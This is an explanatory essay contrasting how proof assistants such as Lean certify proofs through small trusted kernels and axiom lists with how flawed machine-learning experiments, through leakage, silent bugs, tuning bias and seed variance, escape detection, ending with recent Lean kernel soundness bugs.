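# Why flawed machine-learning experiments are harder to catch than bad axioms in a proof assistant

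## What a proof checker certifies and what an experiment reports

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that lets people write proofs in a formal language and checks them mechanically. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct (the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Mathematicians later adopted it for their own work. It appeals to them because it eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a trust bottleneck: no researcher can personally verify every result.

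Machine learning relies mostly on experiments rather than proofs. A researcher who claims that a new training method beats an old one usually runs both on some data and reports two numbers. People make mistakes in both proofs and experiments, but the mistakes in experiments are less likely to be found.

That difference matters more now that AI systems produce both proofs and experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and formulated it fully in Lean. AI research agents also plan, code, run and write up machine-learning experiments with little human help. Readers can use a program to recheck the Lean proof, but for an experiment they have only the paper and possibly the code.

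### From a statement to the kernel

Suppose an author wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first writes the statement in Lean's language, roughly "for all natural numbers m and n, if m is even and n is even, then m + n is even". The word "even" refers to a library definition, under which a number is even if it equals r + r for some r.

The proof on paper is that m is a + a and n is b + b, so m + n is (a + b) + (a + b). Most authors don't spell this out for the machine. They call tactics, which are small programs that each carry out part of the reasoning. Here, one tactic unpacks the two assumptions and another does the algebra. An AI system can write the list of tactics in place of a human author, or try thousands of lists until one works.

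All of these routes produce a proof term. Lean parses the text, expands the abbreviations and translates the result into a much simpler core language. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* calls this translation elaboration. In the core language, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "natural number". The proof term here is a function that takes two numbers, with evidence that each is even, and returns evidence that their sum is even.

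The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof. It infers the type of the proof term and compares that type with the stated theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, treats this comparison as central. If the algebra is wrong or a case is missing, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the proof.

So nobody needs to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. A faulty tactic can build a faulty term, but the kernel still checks that term. Rocq has the same design, and its manual calls the principle the de Bruijn criterion. Under this principle, the part that people must trust should be small, while everything around it can be as complicated as necessary. The kernel can be small because the proof term already contains every step. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician John Cook applies this to AI, saying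 that a model may well generate a wrong proof, but the proof assistant will then reject it.

Mathematicians already rely on proof checkers. Alexeev and Mixon settled a Paul Erdős problem that carried a $1,000 prize, and they say they used ChatGPT to "vibe code" the formal proof (quoted in de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*). Computational Complexity reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same family of fluid equations as OpenAI's result, released three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back another because its verification had not finished.

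The guarantee covers only the proof term, not everything an author's files may do while producing it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that readers write the statement in their own file and have a separate tool replay the proof against it, if possible also using a second, independently written kernel.

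### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes the classes of two related objects equal when objects are sorted into classes.

Anybody can add an axiom in a single line, and Lean cannot check whether it is true or contradicts the others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a crude example, declaring a false proposition as an axiom and then proving that 2 = 5. It also gives a much subtler one. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of every type cannot treat lists of numbers differently from other lists, and programmers use this fact to reason about their code. A competent reader could easily accept the same principle as an axiom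 in Lean, where it yields a contradiction.

Lean records every axiom a proof depends on, including those it inherits through other lemmas. The command `#print axioms` lists them by name, and the list normally has at most three entries, so a bad axiom is easy to find even if it was declared ten files away. The reader still has to judge whether an extra axiom is harmless.

The same list also shows whether a theorem depends on unfinished work. An author who wants to postpone part of a proof types "sorry" in its place, and Lean continues with a warning. The word "sorry" uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The double blue tick in Lean's editor can mislead, because it appears beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even when a lemma it uses still contains a "sorry". The theorem's axiom list will include `sorryAx`.

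The kernel cannot certify that the theorem means what its author intended. If the library had defined "even" wrongly, the kernel would have accepted a correct proof about the wrong numbers. This is a statement error, and only someone who reads the statement and its definitions can find it. In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, de Moura calls that reading a human contract that no amount of automation can remove. Cook thinks it is far more likely that someone is trying to prove the wrong thing than that the theorem prover has failed. He looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software for drones and found that the guarantee held for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

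### An experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 chest scans that a doctor has labelled "diseased" or "healthy", and a new method for training a model to tell them apart. The method has to beat a baseline, which is an established method used for comparison. The pipeline is the whole process from the raw scans through training and evaluation to the reported number.

The researcher first splits the data. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives 60, 20 and 20 percent as an example of common proportions, which here means 6,000 scans for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The researcher trains a model with each method and uses the validation scans to compare different settings. The test scans should stay untouched until the end, when the researcher uses them to score each model with a metric, which is a rule that turns predictions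 into a number. The two scores then go side by side in a table.

For a model h and a test set S, the score is an average:

R̂(h, S) = (1/|S|) Σ e(h(x), y)

Here x is a scan, y is its label, and e is 1 if the model gets the scan wrong and 0 otherwise. The paper's claim is about the error rate on all the scans the model might ever be given. Nobody can compute that rate, so the paper uses the average of e over 2,000 scans as an estimate. The estimate is valid only if nothing went wrong earlier in the experiment.

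An experiment can go wrong before training starts. The dataset may contain the same scan twice, or labels that belong to other patients, and the program reads them without reporting an error.

Data leakage, in which information from the test data or from the answer reaches the model before the test, usually begins when the data are split. It can be as crude as having no separate test set, but it can also look like ordinary data preparation. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, points out that rescaling the brightness of all 10,000 scans together before splitting them lets the test scans influence the training data. If one patient contributed four scans and the split is random, some may land in training and others in the test, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023)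 adds two more forms. In one, an input is a close proxy for the answer, as a prescription for blood-pressure tablets would be in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other, the training data come from a later date than the test data, so the model is trained on information from after the events it is meant to predict.

Such errors are not rare. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered surveys from 17 fields that found them in a total of 329 papers. The radiology survey found problems in all 62 papers it reviewed. Kapoor and Narayanan also reexamined the data and code of papers on predicting civil wars. Every paper that claimed a clear win for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage. They judged that nobody could have caught any of these errors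 by reading the papers.

Training also introduces bugs, and a badly configured network seldom produces an error message. In his 2019 post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Andrej Karpathy writes that "most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse," and he gives several examples. Programmers often mirror images to get more training data, and if a label depends on left and right, they have to mirror the label too. If they forget, the network can still do pretty well, because it learns to spot mirrored images and flip its own answers. Limiting the wrong quantity during training can make the network ignore the most unusual examples. An off-by-one error can give a model the item it is supposed to predict as part of its input.

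Even a bug that makes results only slightly worse can mislead in a comparison. If it affects only the baseline, it makes the new method look better.

The baseline can also lose when the code has no bugs. Both methods have settings to tune, such as how large a step training takes at each update, and researchers naturally spend longer tuning their own method. Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cite a series of language modelling papers that had credited their gains to new network designs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed in 2018 that the gains came from better tuning, and that a design hardly modified since 1997 performed best when all the designs were tuned with equal care.

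Chance also affects an experiment's score. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and it can determine the data split, the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. Rerunning the same code with the same seed should give the same result, but changing the seed changes the score. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this variation on five tasks by changing one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, while holding the others fixed. The choice of data caused the most variance, while the starting values and the search for good settings each generally caused less than half as much. Overall, the variation was about as large as the individual improvements that researchers publish.

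In the chest-scan example, if a model is wrong on 10 percent of scans, sampling alone gives its score on 2,000 test scans a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A half-point lead over the baseline could easily be noise. A researcher who tries five seeds for the new method, reports the best and runs the baseline once will often find such a lead even when the new method is no better.

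The metric can also mislead. If 5 scans in 100 show disease, a model that labels every scan healthy is 95 percent accurate but misses every case of disease. Finally, a person or script copies the results into a table, where a figure from last week's run looks just like one from today's.

### The claim in three parts

The idea that flawed experiments are harder to catch than bad axioms bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

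1. A pipeline with a bug in it often gives a plausible output. This is a claim about software and data, and it would be false if most bugs crashed the program or produced absurd scores.
2. Experiments have no small trusted checker, that is, no compact program that could take a finished experiment from anyone and accept or reject it. Tests for particular faults do exist. Karpathy, for instance, recommends checking the training loss before training begins, which for two equally likely classes should be about 0.69. A model can pass that test and still have seen half the test patients.
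3. Results that look like success get less checking. This one is about the people, or the AI systems, that do the looking.

If bugs give plausible numbers and no checker exists, many errors will survive even when researchers inspect good and bad results equally hard, but those errors won't particularly favor the new method. If researchers stop looking for bugs once they like the result, the surviving errors will tend to make methods look successful when they aren't, and a literature built on those results will have the same bias.

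Mathematicians presumably hope for particular results too, but the kernel runs the same check on every proof, so their hopes cannot affect that part of the work. A person still has to read the theorem statement, and hopes can affect that reading.

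## Why proofs can have a small trusted checker and experiments cannot

No program can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. But a program can always tell whether a given formal proof proves its statement, which is all a proof checker has to do. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, call this difference between finding and checking proofs the basis of computer mathematics.

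The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing one of the first checkers, Automath, around 1966. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he compares a program that finds proofs to a professor, who does the harder work but can choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to take in whatever is taught.

He also explains why the checker needs only the text of the proof. A program that checks chess games keeps the board in memory and tests each move against the position, but a program that checks mathematics cannot look up all the numbers to see whether a statement about them is true, because there are too many. It can only compare each line with the lines before it, so everything that decides whether the proof is correct is in the proof. A claim about chest scans also depends on facts about the patients that are not in the paper.

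### The de Bruijn criterion

A checker can be small because logic has few rules. One rule is that B follows from "A" and "if A then B". To check a step that cites this rule, the program finds the two earlier lines and confirms that they have the right form and that the new line is B, whatever A and B are about. The same program can check a proof with ten steps and a proof with ten million, though the longer proof takes more time.

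Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it offers "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". That requires the system to write out the whole proof in a form that other programs can read. Someone who doubts that a proof passed can then run their own checker.

Automath showed early on that this was practical. In the early 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated an entire textbook on the foundations of analysis into its language, and the computers of the time could check it. In *Automath*, Wiedijk presents a new checker for the same family of languages, written in C decades after the original.

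Whether anyone can inspect a checker depends on its size. HOL Light, another proof assistant, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. With NQTHM, an older prover, a doubter would have had less to read by checking the proofs directly. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) recalls a remark by J Moore, one of NQTHM's creators, that for a long time the prover's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked.

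### The LCF design

Complete proofs take up a lot of memory. Robin Milner's first proof checker, built at Stanford in 1972, stored them on a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. Dozens of researchers shared that computer, according to Paulson's *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). When Milner built a successor, LCF, in Edinburgh, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

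Because the proofs are not stored, Milner used the programming language to guarantee that every theorem had been proved. He defined a data type called `thm`, whose values are theorems, and ordinary code cannot create these values directly. The program starts with the axioms, and only the functions for the rules of inference can make new theorems. The function for the rule above takes the theorem "if A then B" and the theorem "A", returns the theorem "B", and fails on any other input.

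A user can then write a tactic of any complexity, and any theorem it returns must follow from the axioms by valid steps. In the symposium slides *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, Paulson (2012) points out that a bad tactic wastes the user's time but does not make the system unsound.

Isabelle still works this way. But an LCF-style system normally produces no certificate for an outsider to check, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. Paulson therefore treats LCF as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion. In both designs, though, a correct kernel is enough to rule out an invalid proof, whoever wrote it.

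### What remains to doubt

Pollack imagines receiving computer files that supposedly contain a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He would ask whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, and whether the statement they derive is Fermat's last theorem. A machine can check the derivation, but only a person can check that the statement is the right one, because that requires comparing it with an idea in a mathematician's head.

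That person does not have to read the whole proof. Pollack's list has only the assumptions, the theorem statement and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The proof may contain thousands of lemmas, but the checker has verified them. So a reader only has to question the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

Pollack cautions that the software displaying the theorem has to display it correctly, or the reader will approve a different statement from the one the kernel checked. The compiler, operating system and processor could also be faulty. He doesn't believe that independent platforms would wrongly agree, so running the checker on several of them removes most of that worry.

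Running a checker on a different computer does not help if the checker itself has a bug, so people write a second checker. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a complete second checker for Lean that can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. Lean (2026) also lists two written in Rust. A second checker can fail too. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic) describes a bug in Lean's kernel that let through a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, which the independent checker Nanoda also missed.

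De Bruijn did not expect proof checking to give an absolute guarantee. But every proof in Lean goes through the same few checkers, so fixing a bug in one of them makes all later proofs safer. Machine-learning researchers share libraries too, but they usually write at least part of each pipeline from scratch, and nobody has tested that part before.

### A score without its history

Even in mathematics, a computer's output is not automatically a proof. De Bruijn imagines a program that searches through every case of a counting problem and prints that there are 24,103 solutions. He would not call that output a proof, even if someone had proved the program, the compiler and the operating system correct. At most, there is a proof that the problem has 24,103 solutions if an ideal machine running the program would find that many.

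His remedy is to make the program write out a proof as it searches, so that a checker can verify it. Mathematicians have turned large computations into formal proofs. The proof of the four-colour theorem originally depended on a computer calculation that nobody could check by hand, and Georges Gonthier later formalised the entire argument, including the cases the computer had handled.

An experiment also prints a score, but that score is used to support a claim about scans that nobody has taken yet, such as "Method A beats method B on data of this kind." Suppose the new model labels 1,740 of the 2,000 test scans correctly, which is 87 percent. A good method in a sound pipeline could get that score, but so could a mediocre method that was trained on data from some of the test patients.

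Neither an LCF theorem nor an experiment's score carries a record of how it was produced. Readers can still trust the theorem because only valid steps can create one, whereas any code can output a score. Copying Milner's design for LCF would require a data type for valid experimental results, with functions that could build one only from a sound experiment. Some of these functions would be easy to write, such as a scoring function that rejects any file the model trained on. But if a hospital did not record which scans came from the same patient, no function can reliably keep each patient's scans on one side of the split between training and test data.

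It is also possible to write part of the claim as a theorem. If R(h) is the model's true error rate and R̂(h, S) is its error rate on n test scans, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far apart they are likely to be:

P(|R̂(h, S) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 2,000 scans, the right-hand side is about 5 percent when ε is 0.03, so the measured error rate will be within about 3 percentage points of the true one roughly 95 percent of the time. Lean can check a proof of this inequality, but the inequality assumes that the test scans are independent draws from the population in question and that nobody used them to choose the model. Lean's kernel cannot check whether these assumptions are true, because they depend on how the hospital collected the scans and how the researcher used them.

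In one respect, machine learning should be easier to check than other sciences. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) notes that a machine-learning experiment typically needs nothing from the outside world except the training and test data. Anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can therefore run it again, which is rarely possible with a field trial.

Rerunning an experiment can reveal that someone copied a number wrongly into a table, but not that the pipeline has a bug, because the same code makes the same mistake on the same data. Running a proof checker on multiple platforms, as Pollack describes, has the same weakness, since a faulty checker will accept the same bad proof on every computer. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Position Paper* that getting the same output from the same code is not enough for replication, by which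 they mean reaching the same scientific conclusion.

Independent replication gives better evidence, because a second programmer may not repeat the first one's mistake. But new code and new data almost never give exactly the same score. If the original experiment gave 87 percent and the replication gives 82, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether either experiment went wrong, or which one.

### Assumptions that no command can list

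The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that a hypothesis predicts nothing by itself. It needs auxiliary hypotheses about the instruments, the data and everything else that could affect the outcome. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* writes this as a formula:

H & A₁ & … & Aₙ ⇒ P

H is the hypothesis, the A's are the auxiliary hypotheses and P is the prediction. If P is false, then H or at least one of the A's is false, but logic alone does not determine which. The legal case depended on a calculation that so many incidents during one nurse's shifts were very unlikely to occur by chance. The calculation assumed, among other things, that an incident in one shift did not affect the chance of an incident in the next. If that assumption was wrong, the improbable result might only have shown that the assumptions were bad.

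In the chest-scan experiment, H is the hypothesis that the new method is better than the baseline. The prediction that it will score higher also depends on correct labels, separate patients in the training and test sets, working scoring code and equally careful tuning. If the new method scores lower, its inventor can reasonably suspect a bug. But one of these auxiliary hypotheses may also be false when it scores higher, as happened with the language models whose apparent gains came from better tuning.

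An experiment can go wrong in this way without any coding errors. Herrmann and colleagues cite work on methods for predicting survival times, in which almost any method, including a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the choice of datasets, metric and way of combining the results.

Physicists have a practical answer to Duhem. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the Higgs boson's discovery, describes how they compare two theories under identical auxiliary hypotheses and test those hypotheses separately, under many conditions. Physicists had tested some of these hypotheses extensively before the collider existed. Machine-learning researchers can do much of this. They can use the same data split and scoring code for the two methods they are comparing, so that some errors affect both scores equally, and they can test parts of the pipeline separately.

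Researchers cannot get a complete list of an experiment's assumptions to test. *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) repeats Duhem's point that nobody can be sure of having accounted for all of them. Lean's `#print axioms` can list every axiom a proof uses because the proof has to name each one. An experiment can depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down, such as that each patient appears only once.

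### Judging a method by its result

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. They disagreed about which detectors worked. To tell whether a detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves for it to detect, and to know that, they needed a working detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It arises when people can judge an experiment only by whether it gave the right answer, and the right answer is what they are trying to find out.

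Machine-learning researchers can often avoid part of the problem by running the baseline first. If other groups report 85 percent for the baseline on the same scans, the pipeline should give about 85. The new method has no established score to compare with, so if it gets 87 percent, nobody knows whether a correct experiment would have given 84.

The regress is harder to escape in interpretability, which tries to explain how models reach their answers. Some methods rank the words in a text by how much they influenced a classifier. Checking a ranking requires knowing which words the classifier really relied on. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that this information is rarely available for a model trained on natural data, and that finding it is arguably the whole purpose of the methods.

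That work therefore added or replaced words in texts so that it was known which words gave the label away, and then measured how well each method found them. One simple method, which uses the classifier's gradients, did decently on most kinds of planted words but came near the bottom on most of the metrics researchers normally use to judge explanations. People who relied on those metrics would have dismissed it, even though it could find the right words.

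Planting a known answer in a text lets researchers test a method without circular reasoning, but only on the planted cases. Applying the result to ordinary text requires another auxiliary hypothesis, that a method able to find inserted words will also find what matters there.

### One alarm for proofs and several for experiments

When a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof of False, anyone can tell that something is wrong, whatever branch of mathematics the proof came from and without understanding the steps that led there. Such a proof exists whenever the axioms contradict one another. If a kernel bug lets in a statement that the system can disprove, somebody can combine that statement with its disproof to prove False.

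A proof of False reveals that the axioms are inconsistent, but somebody has to find it. Since provability is undecidable, no program can always tell whether such a proof exists. A false axiom may also be consistent with the others. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's axioms are consistent, adding the false axiom that they are inconsistent would not lead to a contradiction. The added axiom would still appear in the list of axioms.

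Researchers cannot tell from a score alone that a machine-learning experiment is flawed, because even 50 percent or 100 percent can be the correct result of a sound experiment. They therefore create situations in which they know what the pipeline should do.

One test is to shuffle the labels before running the whole pipeline, so that they are unrelated to the scans. The model should then do no better than chance on the test set. If it does better, either information about the test labels is reaching the model or the scoring code is wrong.

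Another test in Karpathy's recipe is to train the model repeatedly on one small batch. A network of reasonable size should be able to memorise ten scans and get its error on them close to zero. If it can't, something is probably wrong with the inputs, the model or the training code.

Neither test covers the whole pipeline, as these faults show:

| Fault in the chest-scan pipeline | Shuffled labels | Memorising one batch |
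|---|---|---|
| The program tests the model on scans from the training set | Caught, if the model memorises them | Missed |
| The program uses all the labels to select image features before the split | Usually caught | Missed |
| A loading error turns every third scan black | Missed | Caught, if the batch has black scans with different labels |
| A sorting error gives patients each other's labels | Missed | Missed, because a model can memorise wrong labels |
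| One patient's scans are in both training and test sets | Missed, unless all of that patient's scans keep a common label | Missed |
| The researcher hardly tuned the baseline | Missed | Missed |

Shuffling the labels misses some leaks because it breaks the link between the leaked information and the labels. A model can use a record of blood-pressure tablets to identify patients with high blood pressure, but not to predict random labels. It therefore passes the test by scoring at chance, and the leak returns when the researcher restores the real labels.

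The researcher also has to know what accuracy to expect by chance. When only 5 scans in 100 show disease, a model can score 95 percent on shuffled labels without any leak, by always predicting "no disease". If the classes are equally common, chance accuracy is 50 percent, but the score on 2,000 scans has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. One shuffled run would not reliably reveal a leak that raises accuracy by half a percentage point. Many runs might, but each requires training the model again.

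Experienced researchers also notice odd results. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter describes two systems that performed identically because of a bug in preparing their outputs for evaluation. When a student's simple model got 100 percent on a difficult task, he told the student that the test data had probably leaked. He recommends spending an hour or two looking through the data, outputs and scores, which he says will find many problems but not all. Such checks work best when results look strange. If a leak had raised the student's score to a believable 87 percent, Reiter would have had little reason to suspect it from the score alone.

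### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel cannot detect when a theorem does not say what its author meant. Such a theorem resembles an experiment that measures the wrong thing, so the contrast between proofs and experiments may seem overstated. Naskręcki's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separates translating a statement into Lean from searching for its proof. Even if an AI system does both, the kernel checks only that the proof matches the statement.

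A recent software project shows how much can depend on what a theorem states. AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that returned the data unchanged at both steps, without compressing it, would satisfy this theorem too. The project's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is empirical evidence rather than proof.

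A programmer then had an AI agent test the Lean code with more than 105 million generated inputs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reports that the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a malformed archive could crash the program in a part that no theorem covered, and it found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

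Paulson thinks such problems matter less in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually exist before anyone formalises them, although errors are still possible. He worries more about formal models of the real world. He says people in computer security have often formalised protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they want. A proof about such a model has much the same weakness as an experiment on badly chosen data, and the kernel cannot detect it.

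Machine-learning researchers use the term "validity" for the corresponding question of whether an experiment measures what they intend it to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out conditions that must hold before a benchmark score can support a broader scientific conclusion. Herrmann and colleagues are puzzled that the field has given validity so little attention.

The objection is right about statements, but the rest of the contrast still holds. A reader can look for a statement error in one theorem and the definitions behind it. Paulson adds that a readable proof can help, because its steps take an unexpected turn when a definition is wrong. The reader of an experiment has to check both whether accuracy on these scans was the right thing to measure and whether the pipeline measured it correctly. For a proof, the kernel does the equivalent of the second check by verifying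 that the proof establishes the theorem as stated.

### Certificates for training runs

Cryptography can provide a checker for the computations in an experiment. In a proof of training, the trainer first publishes a short digital fingerprint of the data, the code and the model's starting values, which makes it practically impossible to swap them later. After training, the trainer publishes a certificate that the final model came from running that code on those data. Others can check the certificate with much less work than retraining the model would take, and in some schemes they never see the data. A similar certificate can cover the test score.

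Pollack rejected a comparable idea for mathematics, in which a cryptographic certificate would show that some tool had checked a theorem. He thought a checker should accept a theorem only by checking its proof. That is reasonable when checking a proof takes little computation. A large training run may cost more than any reader can afford to repeat, so a certificate would be much more useful for such a run. It would rule out an invented score, or a model trained on data other than the data named in the paper.

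But it would certify a buggy experiment as readily as a sound one. If the same patient is in both halves of the data, the certificate still confirms that the program ran on those data and got 87 percent. It also doesn't reveal how many other runs there were. A researcher could train with five random seeds and publish a valid certificate for the best. Pollack raises a similar problem with proofs that depend on coin tosses. He might believe one if he tossed the coin himself, but a written record would not convince him, because someone could have chosen the tosses to get the desired result. A scheme could make the researcher commit to one seed in advance, but it would also have to prevent unreported attempts with other settings.

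In de Bruijn's example, a certificate would establish that the program printed 24,103. A mathematician could then finish the argument by proving that the program counts correctly. For the chest scans, someone could prove that the scoring code computes accuracy correctly, but they would still need someone at the hospital to say where the scans came from.

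## How bad axioms and kernel bugs have been found

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 0 − 1 is 0. Newcomers often forget this. Suppose an author needs the fact that taking b away from a and then adding it back gives a. They can't find it in the library, so they declare it as an axiom:

```
axiom sub_then_add (a b : Nat) : a - b + b = a

theorem zero_eq_one : 0 = 1 := (sub_then_add 0 1).symm

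#print axioms zero_eq_one
-- 'zero_eq_one' depends on axioms: [sub_then_add]
```

The axiom is true only when b is no larger than a. For a = 0 and b = 1, Lean evaluates 0 − 1 + 1 as 0 + 1 = 1, so the axiom becomes 1 = 0. The theorem swaps the two sides with `symm`, and the kernel accepts it. The author can then prove any statement from 0 = 1.

The last line above is the output of `#print axioms`. Neither the kernel nor the command checks whether `sub_then_add` is true, but the reader now has only one line to examine, and trying a few small numbers is enough to refute it. Lean's library has a correct version, which requires b ≤ a.

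The author might never run into the contradiction. If they only subtract smaller numbers from larger ones, they could prove hundreds of true theorems with this axiom. `sub_then_add` would still appear in each theorem's list of axioms.

A short list of axioms helps most when the project is long. *CollatzLayerA v8.1 Formal Verification of the Collatz Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) is a claimed proof with 2,636 lines, 215 theorems and no "sorry". It declares two axioms, which its description calls "structurally justified". A sceptic can start with those two axioms and may not need to read anything else.

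The list also shows when a proof relies on more software than the kernel. Some tactics save time by running compiled code and having the kernel accept the answer. Lean records this as an axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`. According to the Lean Language Reference, such a proof depends on Lean's compiler and on any library annotation that replaces a definition with faster code. External checkers cannot verify these proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

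The command that lists a proof's axioms is ordinary interface code, and Rute (2025) warned that it may have bugs. He wanted a checking tool to collect the axioms separately. Comparator, the strictest of Lean's official checking tools, lets the user specify which axioms a proof may use. The sample settings in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* permit only the three standard axioms.

### Whether the standard axioms are safe

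If the three standard axioms contradicted one another, the list would look normal and every Lean proof would be worthless. Mario Carneiro, who later wrote the independent checker lean4lean, showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a slightly strengthened version of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is consistent. The strengthened version also assumes, for each whole number n, that n inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove there are any.

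This moves the doubt from Lean to set theory, where mathematicians have looked for contradictions for much longer, but it can't remove the doubt. Carneiro notes that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, nobody can directly prove within Lean anything that would imply Lean's unconditional soundness.

His proof is also limited to the logic of Lean 3, and Lean 4 has added features since. One is the nested inductive type, a data type defined with the help of another, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. These features change the logic enough that his proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4, although later work by Ullrich covers some of the changes.

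Carneiro has since reported an error in his earlier proof. Part of it sorted typing arguments into levels and assumed that combining two of them gave the higher of the two levels, when it actually gives their sum. He has therefore downgraded several theorems to conjectures, including one that a term cannot have two really different types. The consistency result still holds because it can be proved without these theorems, but he needs them in some form to prove that a type checker works correctly.

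### Kernel bugs before the summer of 2026

A kernel bug is harder to notice than a bad axiom. In August 2026, the security researcher Jonathan Brossard published another Lean proof that 0 = 1 in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026). This time, `#print axioms` reported that the theorem did not depend on any axioms. The fault was in the kernel that accepted the proof, so the reader had no axiom to look up.

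Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Lean's designers hoped to avoid such bugs with a simpler kernel, and in Lean 3 they apparently did, since nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel during its release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, mostly to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as its original developer, Lawrence Paulson, acknowledges in Machine Logic. He adds that somebody could discover a monstrous new one tomorrow.

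Carneiro found one of the Lean 4 bugs while trying to prove that his checker worked, not by noticing a suspicious proof. He had to show that a small function correctly reports whether an expression contains certain variables, but he couldn't, because the function stored its answer in a limited number of bits. When the answer was too large to fit, the program printed an error and carried on as if the answer were zero. Working backwards from the failed proof, he found a way to derive a contradiction, and Lean's developers fixed the bug after he reported it.

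He thinks ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding such bugs. They tend to be in places the tests hardly cover, because the developer never thought of the case that goes wrong. He recommends writing second kernels independently and proving kernels correct.

People can also get a false proof past a checking tool by giving it malformed data. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed in January that two of Lean's checking tools accepted such a file, while another tool, comparator, rejected it. The maintainer of one of the two tools that accepted it released a fix within six hours.

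In March 2026, Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, to search for kernel bugs and found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The same month, Leonardo de Moura defended Lean's reliance on independent kernels. A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in a kernel that someone else wrote.

Stérin's result gave only weak reassurance about Lean. Brossard lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by the bug that would let through a false proof four months later, so that bug was already in the kernel.

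### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. It contained no "sorry", its axiom list was clean, and the official kernel accepted it. Nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

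On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour later, according to the postmortem that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before they merged it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* dates the release containing the fix to the same day.

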